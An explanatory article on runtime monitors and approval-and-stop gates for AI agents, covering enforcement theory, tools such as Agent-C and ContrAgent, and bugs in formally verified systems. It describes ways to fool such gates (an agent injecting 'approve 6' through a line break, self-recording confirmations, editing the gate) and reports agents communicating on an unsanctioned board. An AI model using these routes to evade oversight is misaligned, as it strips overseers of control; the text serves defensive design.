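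An overseer with a queue of proposals is in the seller's position. Software could lock the overseer's console so that it accepts only a decision on the oldest proposal. This rule is enforceable and would guarantee the first-come-first-served order that the proof of L1 relies on. But if the overseer goes home, the console stays locked and the proposal undecided.

Stop orders are easier to enforce because the agent complies by doing nothing. The gate can enforce the safety property □(stop → □¬execute(a)), which forbids any execution after a stop order, by checking the stop flag before each action. If the agent then takes no further steps, the order has worked. A monitor that can only watch and terminate still cannot enforce L2, but L2 adds very little when the gate already refuses every action after a stop order.

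### Seconds and execution steps

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because it sets a bound on the response time. To apply the rule, the monitor has to receive the passage of time as a series of steps, so the step that breaks the rule is a tick of the clock. The monitor cannot prevent that step, because terminating the program does not stop the clock or end the person's wait.

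If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a terminated target takes no more steps and the count never reaches the limit. The monitor has to terminate the target, since any step it substituted for a refused step would also count.

The same change works for an overseer's decisions. A gate cannot enforce "within half an hour" by blocking actions, but it can enforce "before another 50 actions execute". It counts the actions executed since the proposal arrived and refuses the fifty-first until the overseer decides. A slow overseer therefore slows the agent, and one who never answers stops it after 50 actions. This suits oversight well, since a late decision often matters because of what the agent does in the meantime. It doesn't help when the delay itself causes the damage, such as when an agent needs permission to close a valve on a leaking pipe.

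### Holding actions back

A monitor that can do more than terminate its target can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors called edit automata. When the target attempts an action, an edit automaton either suppresses it or inserts an action of its own into the output. It can let an action through by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, and it can in effect terminate the target by suppressing every action from then on.

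A monitor that can rewrite an execution could replace everything with something harmless, so the definition of enforcement has to rule that out. Ligatti and colleagues require two things:

- soundness: whatever comes out of the monitor obeys the rule;
- transparency: an execution that already obeys the rule comes out unchanged, or at least equivalent.

A gate that blocks everything is sound for S1 and S2, but it is not transparent.

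An edit automaton can protect the customer who pays in advance. Suppose the rule is that each payment must lead to service before the next payment. The automaton suppresses the payment, reports to the seller that it went through, and waits. When the seller attempts to deliver, the automaton releases the payment and the delivery together. If the seller never delivers, the payment never takes effect. The automaton does not make the seller deliver, but the output never contains a payment without a service. Escrow accounts work in much the same way, and so do database transactions, where a group of changes takes effect together or not at all.

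The method works for a class of rules that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, provided that a computer can check the rule on finite executions and that the empty execution obeys it. Their model judges a finite execution as it stands, without repeating its last state forever. A property P is an infinite renewal property when, for every infinite execution σ:

σ ∈ P if and only if infinitely many finite beginnings of σ are in P.

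The automaton holds actions back until the execution so far is in P, then releases them and starts holding back again. If σ obeys the rule, this happens infinitely often, so the automaton eventually releases every action. If σ breaks the rule, this happens only finitely many times, and the output ends at the last release, where it satisfies the rule.

Every safety property is an infinite renewal property. If an execution obeys a safety property, so do all its finite prefixes, and if it violates the property, so does every prefix that includes the violation. Some liveness properties are also infinite renewal properties, such as the rule that an execution that takes any action must eventually include an audit.

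The rule that a program must terminate does not qualify. An endless execution breaks this rule, but it has infinitely many finite beginnings that obey it, because the model counts each one as an execution that stopped there. The automaton would therefore release every action, and the program would run forever.

L1 does not qualify either if several proposals can wait at once. Consider this execution:

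`propose(1), propose(2), approve(1), propose(3), approve(2), propose(4), approve(3), …`

Every proposal gets a decision, so the infinite execution satisfies L1. But at least one proposal is waiting at every point after the start, so the only finite beginning that satisfies L1 is the empty one. An edit automaton would wait for the queue to empty and never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same problem for programs that open and close several resources. A gate that rejects any proposal left unanswered for an hour does guarantee L1, but it is not transparent, because it changes executions in which the overseer would have answered later.

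Holding an action back also requires that its effects can wait. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor pretends to send an e-mail so that it can check what the target does with the reply before deciding whether the e-mail should go out. This fails because no reply will come until the monitor really sends the e-mail, and it cannot take the e-mail back afterward. Delay can also change the effect of an action that depends on the time, such as a share order that may buy at a different price if the monitor releases it an hour late. A monitor also cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it does not have.

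These limits matter a great deal for AI agents, which spend much of their time requesting things from outside systems and acting on the answers. A gate can easily hold back changes to a folder of documents by letting the agent work on a copy, but it usually cannot fake an outside system's answer. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) therefore treats the infinite renewal properties as an upper bound on what monitors can enforce.

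### Events that a monitor can only observe

The ticking clock and the e-mail are both cases where the monitor lacks control over an event. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this into the theory by separating controllable events, which a monitor can prevent by terminating the target, from events it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- after a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time;
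- every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time, unless the system stops first.

Both rules are safety properties. The monitor can observe clock ticks and failures but cannot prevent them. It can enforce the login rule by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed, but it cannot enforce the delivery rule. After a request and three ticks, the execution has not yet broken the rule, so the monitor has to let it continue. If the next event is a fourth tick, the execution breaks the rule, and the monitor has no way to prevent that tick.

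Basin and colleagues strengthen the definition of safety accordingly. Every violation must still show at some finite point and be irreparable, but the last event up to that point must now also be controllable. They prove that a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property in this stronger sense, a program can decide whether a finite execution is the beginning of a permitted one, and the empty execution is permitted. Schneider's conditions were necessary but not sufficient.

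For many rules, software can check in advance whether a monitor can enforce them. Basin and colleagues give an algorithm for rules written as finite automata or in temporal logic, with or without time limits, although it can be slow in the worst case. If a rule is enforceable, they can also construct the monitor. No algorithm can decide enforceability for all rules written as pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack as memory. A stack is useful for rules about undoing, such as the rule that after a failure, the system must undo its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues. A monitor can enforce that rule if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure may occur halfway through the undoing.

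Khoury and Hallé also ask whether a monitor can cause an event, which gives four kinds of event instead of two. The answers for the small approval-and-stop protocol are as follows.

| Event | Can the gate prevent it? | Can the gate cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | No | No |
| Approve | No | No, if the overseer signs approvals with a key the gate lacks |
| Reject | No | Yes |
| Execute | Yes | Yes |
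| Stop order | No | No, if the overseer signs stop orders too |
| Halt | Yes | Yes |
| Clock tick | No | No |

Violations of S1 and S2 always happen at an Execute step, which the gate can prevent. Other rules may need rewording. Suppose a company wants to stop its overseers from approving proposals they have barely read. The gate can't enforce "Nobody approves a proposal within ten seconds of receiving it", because the violation happens at an Approve step, which the gate can't prevent. The company could reword the rule as "No action executes based on an approval given within ten seconds of receiving the proposal", which the gate can enforce by ignoring hasty approvals.

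Whether an event is controllable also depends on how engineers build the system. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), on the EU's data-protection law, points out that a monitor can typically prevent the use of personal data if the system always asks for permission before processing an item. But if an agent calls its tools directly and the gate only receives a log, the gate can observe Execute but not prevent it.

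A gate that can cause events can meet some deadlines. The monitors that Schneider and Basin and colleagues studied act only when an event occurs. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) describes enforcers that can issue commands at any time, and a tool called EnfGuard that applies them to rules with time limits. If it runs fast enough, such an enforcer could guarantee a halt within 35 seconds of receiving a stop order, because it can cause the halt itself. It could also guarantee a decision on every proposal within half an hour, but only by issuing rejections, because it cannot make an overseer read a proposal and reach a judgement.

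### When the verdict is "not yet known"

A monitor that cannot prevent a violation may still be able to report it. The field that studies such monitors is called runtime verification. In the version that Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, presents to students, the monitor gives one of three verdicts after each step. If the monitor can observe every event and any continuation is possible, they mean the following:

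- "true": every continuation satisfies the rule;
- "false": no continuation satisfies it;
- "?": some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

For a single action, S1 can receive any of the three verdicts. The verdict is "?" until either the overseer approves the action, making it "true", or the gate executes the action without approval, making it "false". For S2, the verdict stays "?" unless a violation makes it "false". It never becomes "true", because the definition also covers continuations in which something executes after a halt, even if the gate cannot produce them.

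For L1, the verdict is always "?". After any finite beginning, L1 can still hold, if the overseer decides everything in the queue and no more proposals arrive, or fail, if another proposal arrives and nobody ever decides it. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give this argument for requests and acknowledgements in general and conclude that "no run-time monitor will ever be useful for this property". They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. L2 has the same form, so its verdict is always "?" too.

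An operator therefore learns much more from a "?" for S2 than from a "?" for L1. If the verdict for S2 is still "?" after a million steps, nothing has executed after a halt in those steps, because a violation would have changed the verdict to "false". The verdict for L1 would be "?" whether the overseer had answered every proposal or none.

Some rules are worth monitoring only for a while. Suppose a company's rule is that it must either register a second overseer at the first step or have its only overseer keep checking in forever. If it registers the second overseer, the verdict becomes "true" immediately. If it doesn't, the verdict is "?" from then on, and monitoring further is pointless. Amjad and colleagues prove that this never happens with a safety property, because from any point in an execution, some continuation leads to a definite verdict.

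Researchers have also divided "?" into "currently true" and "currently false", as *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) explains. For L1, the verdict would be "currently false" whenever a proposal is waiting. This may be useful to display, but it is a poor alarm. In the earlier example, agents submit 120 proposals an hour and the overseer decides 100, so the queue soon stops emptying and the verdict stays "currently false" forever, even though L1 holds. A deadline works better. With a limit of half an hour, the verdict becomes "false" as soon as one proposal has waited longer. The operator learns of this too late to meet the deadline for that proposal, but can still add staff or slow the agents down.

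### What the monitor has to observe

All these results assume that the monitor works as described and receives the right events. Schneider states two requirements for this. The first is that the target cannot alter the monitor. An agent that can write to the gate's list of approved numbers can approve its own actions, and one that can edit the gate's code can remove the check. Engineers therefore have to isolate the gate from the agent, for example by running it on a separate machine where the agent has no account. Isolation takes particular care with coding agents, which often need broad permissions.

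The monitor's input must also be correct and complete. One way to achieve this is complete mediation, which means that every relevant action passes through the monitor. Checking every instruction a program executes would slow it down badly, so engineers may forward only the steps that would change the automaton's state or that it would reject. Under "no Send after FileRead", for example, the monitor needs to receive only the first file read and any later attempt to send a message. But the filter that selects these steps then becomes part of the trusted computing base, and Schneider warns that a target able to corrupt the filter can defeat the monitor.

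Even a monitor that meets both requirements can enforce only rules about events it is defined to recognize. The automaton for "no Send after FileRead" does what the operator wants only if "Send" covers every way of sending a message. Schneider notes that there may be many, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". An office agent might send an e-mail, comment on a shared document, or put a sentence in the title of a meeting invitation. If the designers included only e-mail in "Send", the automaton treats the comment and the invitation as "any other step" and lets them through. The proof that no Send follows a FileRead is still valid, because neither the comment nor the invitation counts as a Send.

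Agents sometimes communicate outside the channels their operators intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 incident, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The incident also included an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

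Designers can reduce the problem by listing what they permit instead of what they forbid. If the automaton has transitions only for a short list of known steps, it blocks any kind of step that nobody thought of. The agent is less useful at first, because the automaton also blocks harmless steps that the designers forgot to list. Listing permitted steps also doesn't prevent a permitted step from having an unexpected side effect. If saving a document notifies everyone who follows it, an agent with permission to save documents can send messages.

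A monitor can sometimes infer an event that it cannot observe. Bollig compares several systems in which the observer cannot see errors directly. In one, the visible steps are the same with or without the error, so no monitor can ever detect it. In another, a visible signal follows two steps after every error and never appears otherwise, so the monitor can infer the error from the signal. In a third, the signal also follows every error, but after a delay of any length, so the monitor eventually detects every error but there is no limit on how long this can take.

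## What do current enforcement systems for AI agents guarantee?

Since 2025, several research groups have built gates for language-model agents, and some have proved theorems about these gates. Their papers contain both proofs about a formal model and results from tests. The test results may not carry over to other agents, tasks or attackers. A paper can report either kind of finding as "100 percent", so readers have to check whether the figure comes from a proof or a test.

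### Thirty requirements for a system of agents

The 30 requirements from Allegrini and colleagues are neither proved nor measured for any particular system. They are a list that others could check. Sixteen concern a host agent, which splits a user's request into sub-tasks and hands them to other agents and tools. The other fourteen concern the stages that each sub-task passes through. The first requirement is that every request eventually gets a response:

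AG(Req_U → AF Resp_H)

This formula is written in computation tree logic (CTL), where A means "on every path the system could take", G means "always" and F means "eventually". It has the same form as L1, with requests in place of proposals.

Resp_H becomes true when the host responds, whatever the response contains. If a user asks the host to invest $1,000 and it falsely replies that it has done so, the reply still satisfies the formula. One reply can also satisfy the formula for two requests, because the formula doesn't link responses to particular requests. Another requirement allows the host to respond only after it has started every sub-task. The sub-tasks need not have finished, so the host may report the purchase before it goes through.

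Some of the requirements also conflict when a sub-task fails. A sub-task may start only when the ones it depends on have completed. Suppose the planning agent fails permanently while calculating the risk. Then the transaction agent can never start, so the host may never respond, although the first requirement is that it must. Unless the host switches to a plan without the transaction, it cannot tell the user that the task has failed. A model checker, a program that examines every path of a finite model, could find this conflict if someone built the model. Allegrini and colleagues leave deriving such models from real code to future work.

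### Checking each tool call with a solver

Agent-C enforces requirements of this kind on a running agent and comes with a theorem. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its small policy language, which has five basic forms of rule.

| Form | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Before | Each call of one tool needs an earlier call of another |
| After | Each call of one tool needs a later call of another |
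| Seq | Two particular calls both occur, in a given order |
| Forall | Every call of a tool meets a condition |
| Exists | At least one call of a tool meets a condition |

In one Agent-C example, a shop's customer-service agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. The Before rule for this requires that an earlier lookup by e-mail address found a customer, that this customer owns the order, and that the order exists. Agent-C checks ownership in the shop's database with read-only functions that the tool developers supply.

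When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace of earlier calls. It then uses a solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, to check whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy the policy. If the solver finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can back up to the start of the rejected call and continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. After a set number of failures, it puts an error message in the prompt and lets the agent carry on.

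During the run, Agent-C checks whether some continuation would satisfy the policy. This is the test for cl(P), the safety part of a property in Alpern and Schneider's decomposition, so Agent-C enforces only the safety part of the policy at this stage. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds a marker called End_safe, which means that no more calls will follow, and runs the solver again. Since no continuation is possible, the solver now tests the whole policy, including any After rules.

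The theorem states that every run ending in End_safe complies with the policy, provided the policy can be satisfied. The proof goes through each kind of step. A step can add a tool call or End_safe to the trace only if the solver has given a positive answer. The only exception is the error message, which no policy mentions. If the solver runs out of time, it therefore blocks the call.

The proof also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data while Agent-C is working. This assumption can easily fail in practice. For example, two agents serving the same shop could both check that an order has not been refunded, and then both refund it.

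### Runs that end in error

The theorem does not cover runs in which the model tries to finish and the solver does not give a positive answer. Agent-C ends these runs with a different marker, End_error.

Suppose a policy requires an agent to close every file it opens. The agent opens a file, reads it and writes its final answer. Agent-C cannot close the file on the agent's behalf, so it ends the session with an error and the file stays open. This run breaks the policy but does not contradict the theorem.

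Before and Forall rules still hold in a run that ends in error, because every call passed the solver's check. Rules that require something to happen, such as After, can fail in such a run. For these, the theorem guarantees only that an agent that finishes normally has done what the rule required. The published results do not show how many runs ended in error.

### What the tests add to the theorem

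Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the policy and the percentage in which it also completed the task.

| Model | Gate | Retail: followed | Retail: completed | Airline: followed | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
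| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |

The theorem implies the 100 percent figure for runs that finish normally, so that result mainly shows that the code matches the formal model. The completion rates are more informative because no theorem covers them. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never broke the airline policy, but it failed more than half of the airline tasks. Agent-C raised completion in nearly every comparison, which is impressive for a system designed to block actions. The exception in the table is Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, where AgentSpec, a gate with hand-written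 rules, did slightly better.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 hostile scenarios for each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. In the retail scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a gate carried out the harmful request 29 percent of the time. With Agent-C, the figure was zero for every model. This zero is not a separate finding from policy compliance, because the paper counts a run as harmful only if the agent breaks the policy and achieves the attacker's goal.

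Suppose a stranger knows a customer's e-mail address and order number. The shop's rule accepts an e-mail address as identification, so the agent may open the order and read its details to the stranger. This run complies with the policy and could not count as harmful under the paper's definition.

### Hand-written rules

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) takes a simpler approach and proves no theorem. Each AgentSpec rule names an event, some conditions and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the gate asks the user. The other responses are to stop the agent, to run a prepared action, or to have the language model examine its own plan. If the response is self-examination, the model's output still determines what happens next, so such a rule guarantees little when it fires.

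The conditions are ordinary Python functions that can read the agent's history, so a programmer can use them to check the order of earlier events. The programmer has to write that logic by hand, and no solver checks it. Evaluating the conditions takes about one to three milliseconds, while an agent run takes ten seconds or more.

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped over 90 percent of unsafe code. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and it tried to run code 422 times. In 58 of these attempts, the code lacked the flaw that the instruction asked for. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of the remaining 364, or 91 percent. Most of the misses involved side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25 attempts. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they seemed harmless.

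In tests with household robots, AgentSpec rules cut hazardous actions to zero in all ten categories, while the success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. In eight traffic scenarios, the self-driving software obeyed the law every time. However, the household and coding rules were written for the risks in those test sets. The results show that the language can express such rules, but they are much weaker evidence of protection against risks that nobody has described in advance. When Kamath and colleagues wrote the τ-bench policies as AgentSpec rules, Qwen3-32B still broke the retail policy in about 16 percent of tasks.

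### Rules about order, history and counts

Some violations consist entirely of calls that would be fine on their own. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, illustrate this with four rules for their system, ContrAgent:

- issue a refund only after checking the refund policy;
- do not change a file after its money-laundering check;
- make at most two transfers;
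- after reading untrusted content, get a new confirmation before sending anything.

For each rule, they built a run that breaks it using only calls that also occur in permitted runs. A gate that checks each call in isolation must miss all four violations, but ContrAgent caught them all. The first two rules have the same form as S1 and S2.

ContrAgent stores the part of each rule that remains to be satisfied and simplifies it after every event. If the result is "false", it blocks the call. A block is always justified, but it may come too late. Suppose every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation, and no confirmation may follow the closing of a ticket. If the agent issues a refund and then closes the ticket before any confirmation, the rules can no longer be satisfied. The remaining formula combines "confirm eventually" with "never confirm", but simplification alone may not reveal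 the contradiction. Agent-C would detect it and block the closing, but it has to run a solver query for every call.

The main test used SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service domains and includes both permitted and forbidden requests. The agent ran on the model gemini-2.5-flash.

| Protection | Permitted requests completed (%) | Forbidden requests blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 32 |
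| Rules in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| A second model as judge | 24 | 98 |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

With a weaker model, rules in the prompt blocked only 45 percent of forbidden requests, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent. This is an advantage of a gate whose decisions do not depend on a language model.

ContrAgent's rules caught about 75 percent of 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs known to be unsafe. Xiao and colleagues tested whether misread events explained the misses and found that they had little effect. The rules did not cover the missed cases.

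ContrAgent cut attackers' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent across 22 models in replays of recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. But ContrAgent took its list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment would not have. In 82 percent of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task or put false text in its reply.

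A count of violations can also mislead. On another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed no task four times in a row without breaking a rule. Most violations were of a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed this way rose from zero to between 19 and 59 percent, depending on the domain.

ProbGuard, by Xiao and colleagues, estimates future risk with a learned model of the agent and intervenes when the risk passes a threshold. The model is a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state alone. If the estimated chance of a leak is 8 percent and the threshold is 5 percent, the gate intervenes before the agent has broken any rule. The guarantee is statistical. Given enough recorded runs, the estimated probabilities are likely to be close to the true ones, but only if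 the agent still behaves as it did in those runs. A model update or a new kind of attack can change that behaviour and invalidate the guarantee, whereas the proof of S1 holds for any agent.

### Getting the agent to finish the job

Some gates, often called shields, are also meant to ensure liveness. For rules that require a specific next action after an event, ContrAgent works like Schneider's automaton for the seller and also shows the agent which action is required. The agent can still end the session without taking that action.

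When a rule sets no deadline, ContrAgent waits until the agent tries to end the session. If a confirmation is still missing then, ContrAgent sends a reminder, and it records a failure if the agent ignores the reminder. It can reach this verdict because its logic is for finite traces, where "eventually" means "before the session ends", so an agent that never ends its session never receives a failure verdict under such a rule.

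Each ContrAgent rule is a contract that also includes an assumption about the environment, and the agent must meet the contract's guarantee only if that assumption holds. Suppose a contract requires a confirmation e-mail after every refund and assumes that the mail service always works. If the service fails once, the assumption is false for the whole run, so ContrAgent will find no violation when it scores that run, however many confirmations are missing. A weaker assumption, such as that the service works at some point after each refund, would avoid this.

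*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks liveness before the agent acts. It builds on CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection. In CaMeL, one language model writes a plan as a short Python program, and a second, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted content. CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite-state machine, and a model checker tests every path through it. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the first language model revises the plan.

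Checking an agent's plan before it runs can establish liveness properties that no runtime monitor could confirm. One example is AG(open → AF closed), which requires every open incident ticket to be closed eventually. If the plan closes the ticket in only one branch of an "if" statement, the checker finds the faulty branch before the agent calls any tools.

A plan with a loop fails the requirement to finish, AF(done), unless the checker assumes that the loop eventually ends. This is because CaMeLoT's state machine can either repeat a loop or leave it after each pass, which keeps the model finite however long the loop is, but also allows a path that repeats the loop forever. The assumption that the loop ends is called a fairness assumption, and it is safe if the loop goes through a list of 20 alerts.

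The liveness result applies to the plan, so it holds for the real run only if every tool responds and the ticket system accepts the request to close. CaMeL also still checks each call at runtime, and if it blocks the call that closes the ticket, the ticket stays open even though the plan passed the liveness check.

### Who writes the record

Rules about past events are only as reliable as the trace that records them. In the small approval-and-stop protocol, only the overseer can take the Approve step. In Agent-C's tests, however, the agent itself records the customer's confirmation. Some actions in τ-bench require explicit confirmation, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which the agent calls to add the confirmation to the trace. The tool does nothing else, so it doesn't check whether the customer confirmed.

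Suppose a customer asks what a change of flight would cost, and the model misreads this as consent. It calls action_confirmed and then changes the flight. The run complies with the policy because the trace contains a confirmation before the change, even though the customer never agreed. A hostile customer or a planted instruction could also lead the model to call action_confirmed. To prevent this, the gate could get the answer directly from the customer, for example through a button in the shop's app, and record it itself.

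False entries do more damage to rules about history than to rules about single calls. A $100 limit per refund depends only on the refund the agent is proposing, but one false confirmation can unlock every later action that requires it. An attacker who can delete entries could also keep a counter below its limit. Xiao and colleagues say that ContrAgent relies on the agent framework to report events faithfully, and they do not try to defend that channel.

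ContrAgent's defence against prompt injection has a related weakness. It treats a recipient as untrusted if the address appears in a tool's output but not in the user's message. If the model rewrites the address, for example by changing "bob at example dot com" to a normal e-mail address, the comparison may fail.

### Turning written rules into formulas

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into rules a system can enforce. The review by Dantas and colleagues cited a benchmark on which language models preserved the meaning of a requirement in only about a quarter to a third of cases. Developers of enforcement systems report better results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy for Agent-C, and a small Qwen model using that translation followed the policy in every run and completed 42.1 percent of tasks, the same results as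 with the hand-written version.

For AgentSpec, OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87 percent of risky code in cases it had not seen. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. For household robots, Wang and colleagues report that the rules had a precision of 95.56 percent and stopped 95.56 percent of risky tasks, but they also report a recall of 70.96 percent. Recall is the share of risky tasks caught, so it is unclear which figure is right. Some of o1's rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files named in its examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

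The benchmark tested whether the translation had the right meaning, while the other tests measured how an agent behaved on a limited set of tasks. A mistranslated rule can do well on such tasks if none of them exposes the mistake. Experts also mistranslate rules. Each formula in the following table comes from one of the papers and allows a run that the written rule forbids.

| Source | Written rule | What the formula requires | A run that satisfies only the formula |
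|---|---|---|---|
| Allegrini and colleagues | Calls to tool servers eventually succeed | Each call eventually gets a response | Every call returns an error |
| Kamath and colleagues | Refunds go to the original payment method or the customer's existing gift card | The payment method is the original one, or its identifier contains "gift_card" | The refund goes to a stranger's gift card |
| Xiao and colleagues | After reading untrusted content, the agent needs a new confirmation before sending | Some confirmation comes before the first message | The agent gets a confirmation, reads an untrusted page and sends a message |
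| Nikolaou and colleagues | A ticket must exist throughout, and the agent must resolve or escalate it before finishing | Every open ticket is eventually closed | The agent never opens a ticket |

The gate would let all four runs through, but other parts of a system may catch some of them. For example, the shop's refund tool might reject a stranger's gift card.

ContrAgent translates each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. For the third row, the result would be something like "send nothing before a confirmation", which a busy reviewer could easily accept. The mistake is much easier to spot in the example run. Software could generate short runs that satisfy a formula, and the person who wrote the rule could judge whether each one should be allowed.

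## How have formally verified systems still failed?

Gates for AI agents are too new to have much of a track record, so the best evidence of how formally verified software fails comes from other systems, such as replicated databases and cryptographic libraries. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that had machine-checked proofs, but none in the distributed protocols central to those proofs.

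### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

Each of the three systems runs on several servers. IronFleet and Verdi make the servers execute the same commands in the same order. Chapar stores data and guarantees causal consistency, which means a client who sees an effect can also see its cause. For example, nobody sees a reply without the request it answers.

| System | Lines of code | Aim of the proofs | Interface bugs | Specification bugs | Tool bugs |
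|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | Safety and liveness | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | Safety | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | Safety | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The interface is the code that joins the verified part to the operating system. It reads messages from the network, writes files and converts data between formats. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and ran the servers while a test program duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and returned errors from the operating system. They spent more than eight months on this and searched specifically for protocol mistakes. The developers confirmed every reported problem, although IronFleet's developers did not accept that one of the problems was a bug.

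The 16 bugs have five kinds of cause.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The specification does not cover something users rely on | 1 |
| Wrong requirement | The specification states something other than what its author meant | 1 |
| Wrong assumption about the environment | The network, the disk or the connecting code behaves differently from the model | 8 |
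| Faulty tool | The software that checks proofs or builds the program makes a mistake | 3 |
| Exhausted resource | The program reaches a limit that the model does not have | 3 |

Failures from exhausted resources strictly come from wrong assumptions too, but they are worth separating because they usually appear only after long use or under heavy load, which a short test may not reproduce.

### A duplicated packet and a hidden command

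Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, a simple network protocol that may lose packets, reorder them or deliver them twice. The algorithm that Chapar implements assumes a reliable network. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a run in which this matters:

1. Client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
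3. The network delivers A's first update again.
4. Client C reads "Reply" under the second key and "NA" under the first.

Before a server applies an update, it checks that it has already applied everything the update depends on. The old update passes this check, so the server applies it again and overwrites "Request". Client C now sees a reply to a request that has disappeared, which violates causal consistency. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the model assumes. They suggested fixes such as acknowledgements or a different network protocol.

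A gate with adjustable limits could fail in the same way. Suppose an overseer raises an agent's spending limit to $10,000 for one purchase and then lowers it to $100. If the network redelivers the message that raised the limit and the gate applies it again, the limit returns to $10,000.

Verdi's server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but it did not distinguish these separators from spaces and line breaks in a client's own text. A client could send one read request whose key contained a line break followed by a second request. The server executed both and sent two answers, while the client expected one. From then on, each request received the answer to the previous one, so if the client next asked for the first key, it got the second key's value.

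The verified part of Verdi worked correctly throughout. It received two well-formed commands and could not detect that the client had sent only one.

In the small approval-and-stop protocol, this kind of bug could let an agent approve its own actions. Suppose the gate receives proposals and decisions as lines of text over one connection, and the agent proposes an e-mail whose body contains a line break followed by "approve 6". If the gate reads that line as a decision, it puts proposal 6 on the approved list and executes it. The proof of S1 (nothing executes without approval) is still valid because only the overseer can take the Approve step in the model, but the real gate has let the agent take it.

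Three more of Verdi's bugs concerned files. In one, the server deleted its old saved state before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In another, a server restarting after a crash got a temporary error, such as "too many open files", when opening its saved state. It treated the error as a sign that no saved state existed and answered clients as if the earlier operations had never happened.

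That second mistake would be dangerous in a gate that keeps its halted flag in a file. If the gate restarts after a halt, fails to open the file and treats the flag as off, it resumes executing approved actions. This violates S2 (nothing executes after a halt). A safer gate would start in the halted state whenever it could not read the file.

### A proved design in an unproved program

Sometimes the proof covers only the design, and programmers write the code by hand. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a machine-checked proof, and hundreds of groups have written their own versions of the protocol. In 2026, Lim, Primi and Padhye reported that their employer, Antithesis, had tested several of these versions and found bugs in every one, including HashiCorp Raft, which runs inside widely used infrastructure software. Antithesis sells testing, so it benefits when tests find bugs that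 proofs miss, but it has published its bug report and the test program.

In the test, three servers received random commands while Antithesis disturbed the network between them. After each command, each server computed a short fingerprint of everything it had applied. In one run, all three fingerprints matched after 243 commands, but one server then applied a different 244th command from the other two, which Raft should prevent.

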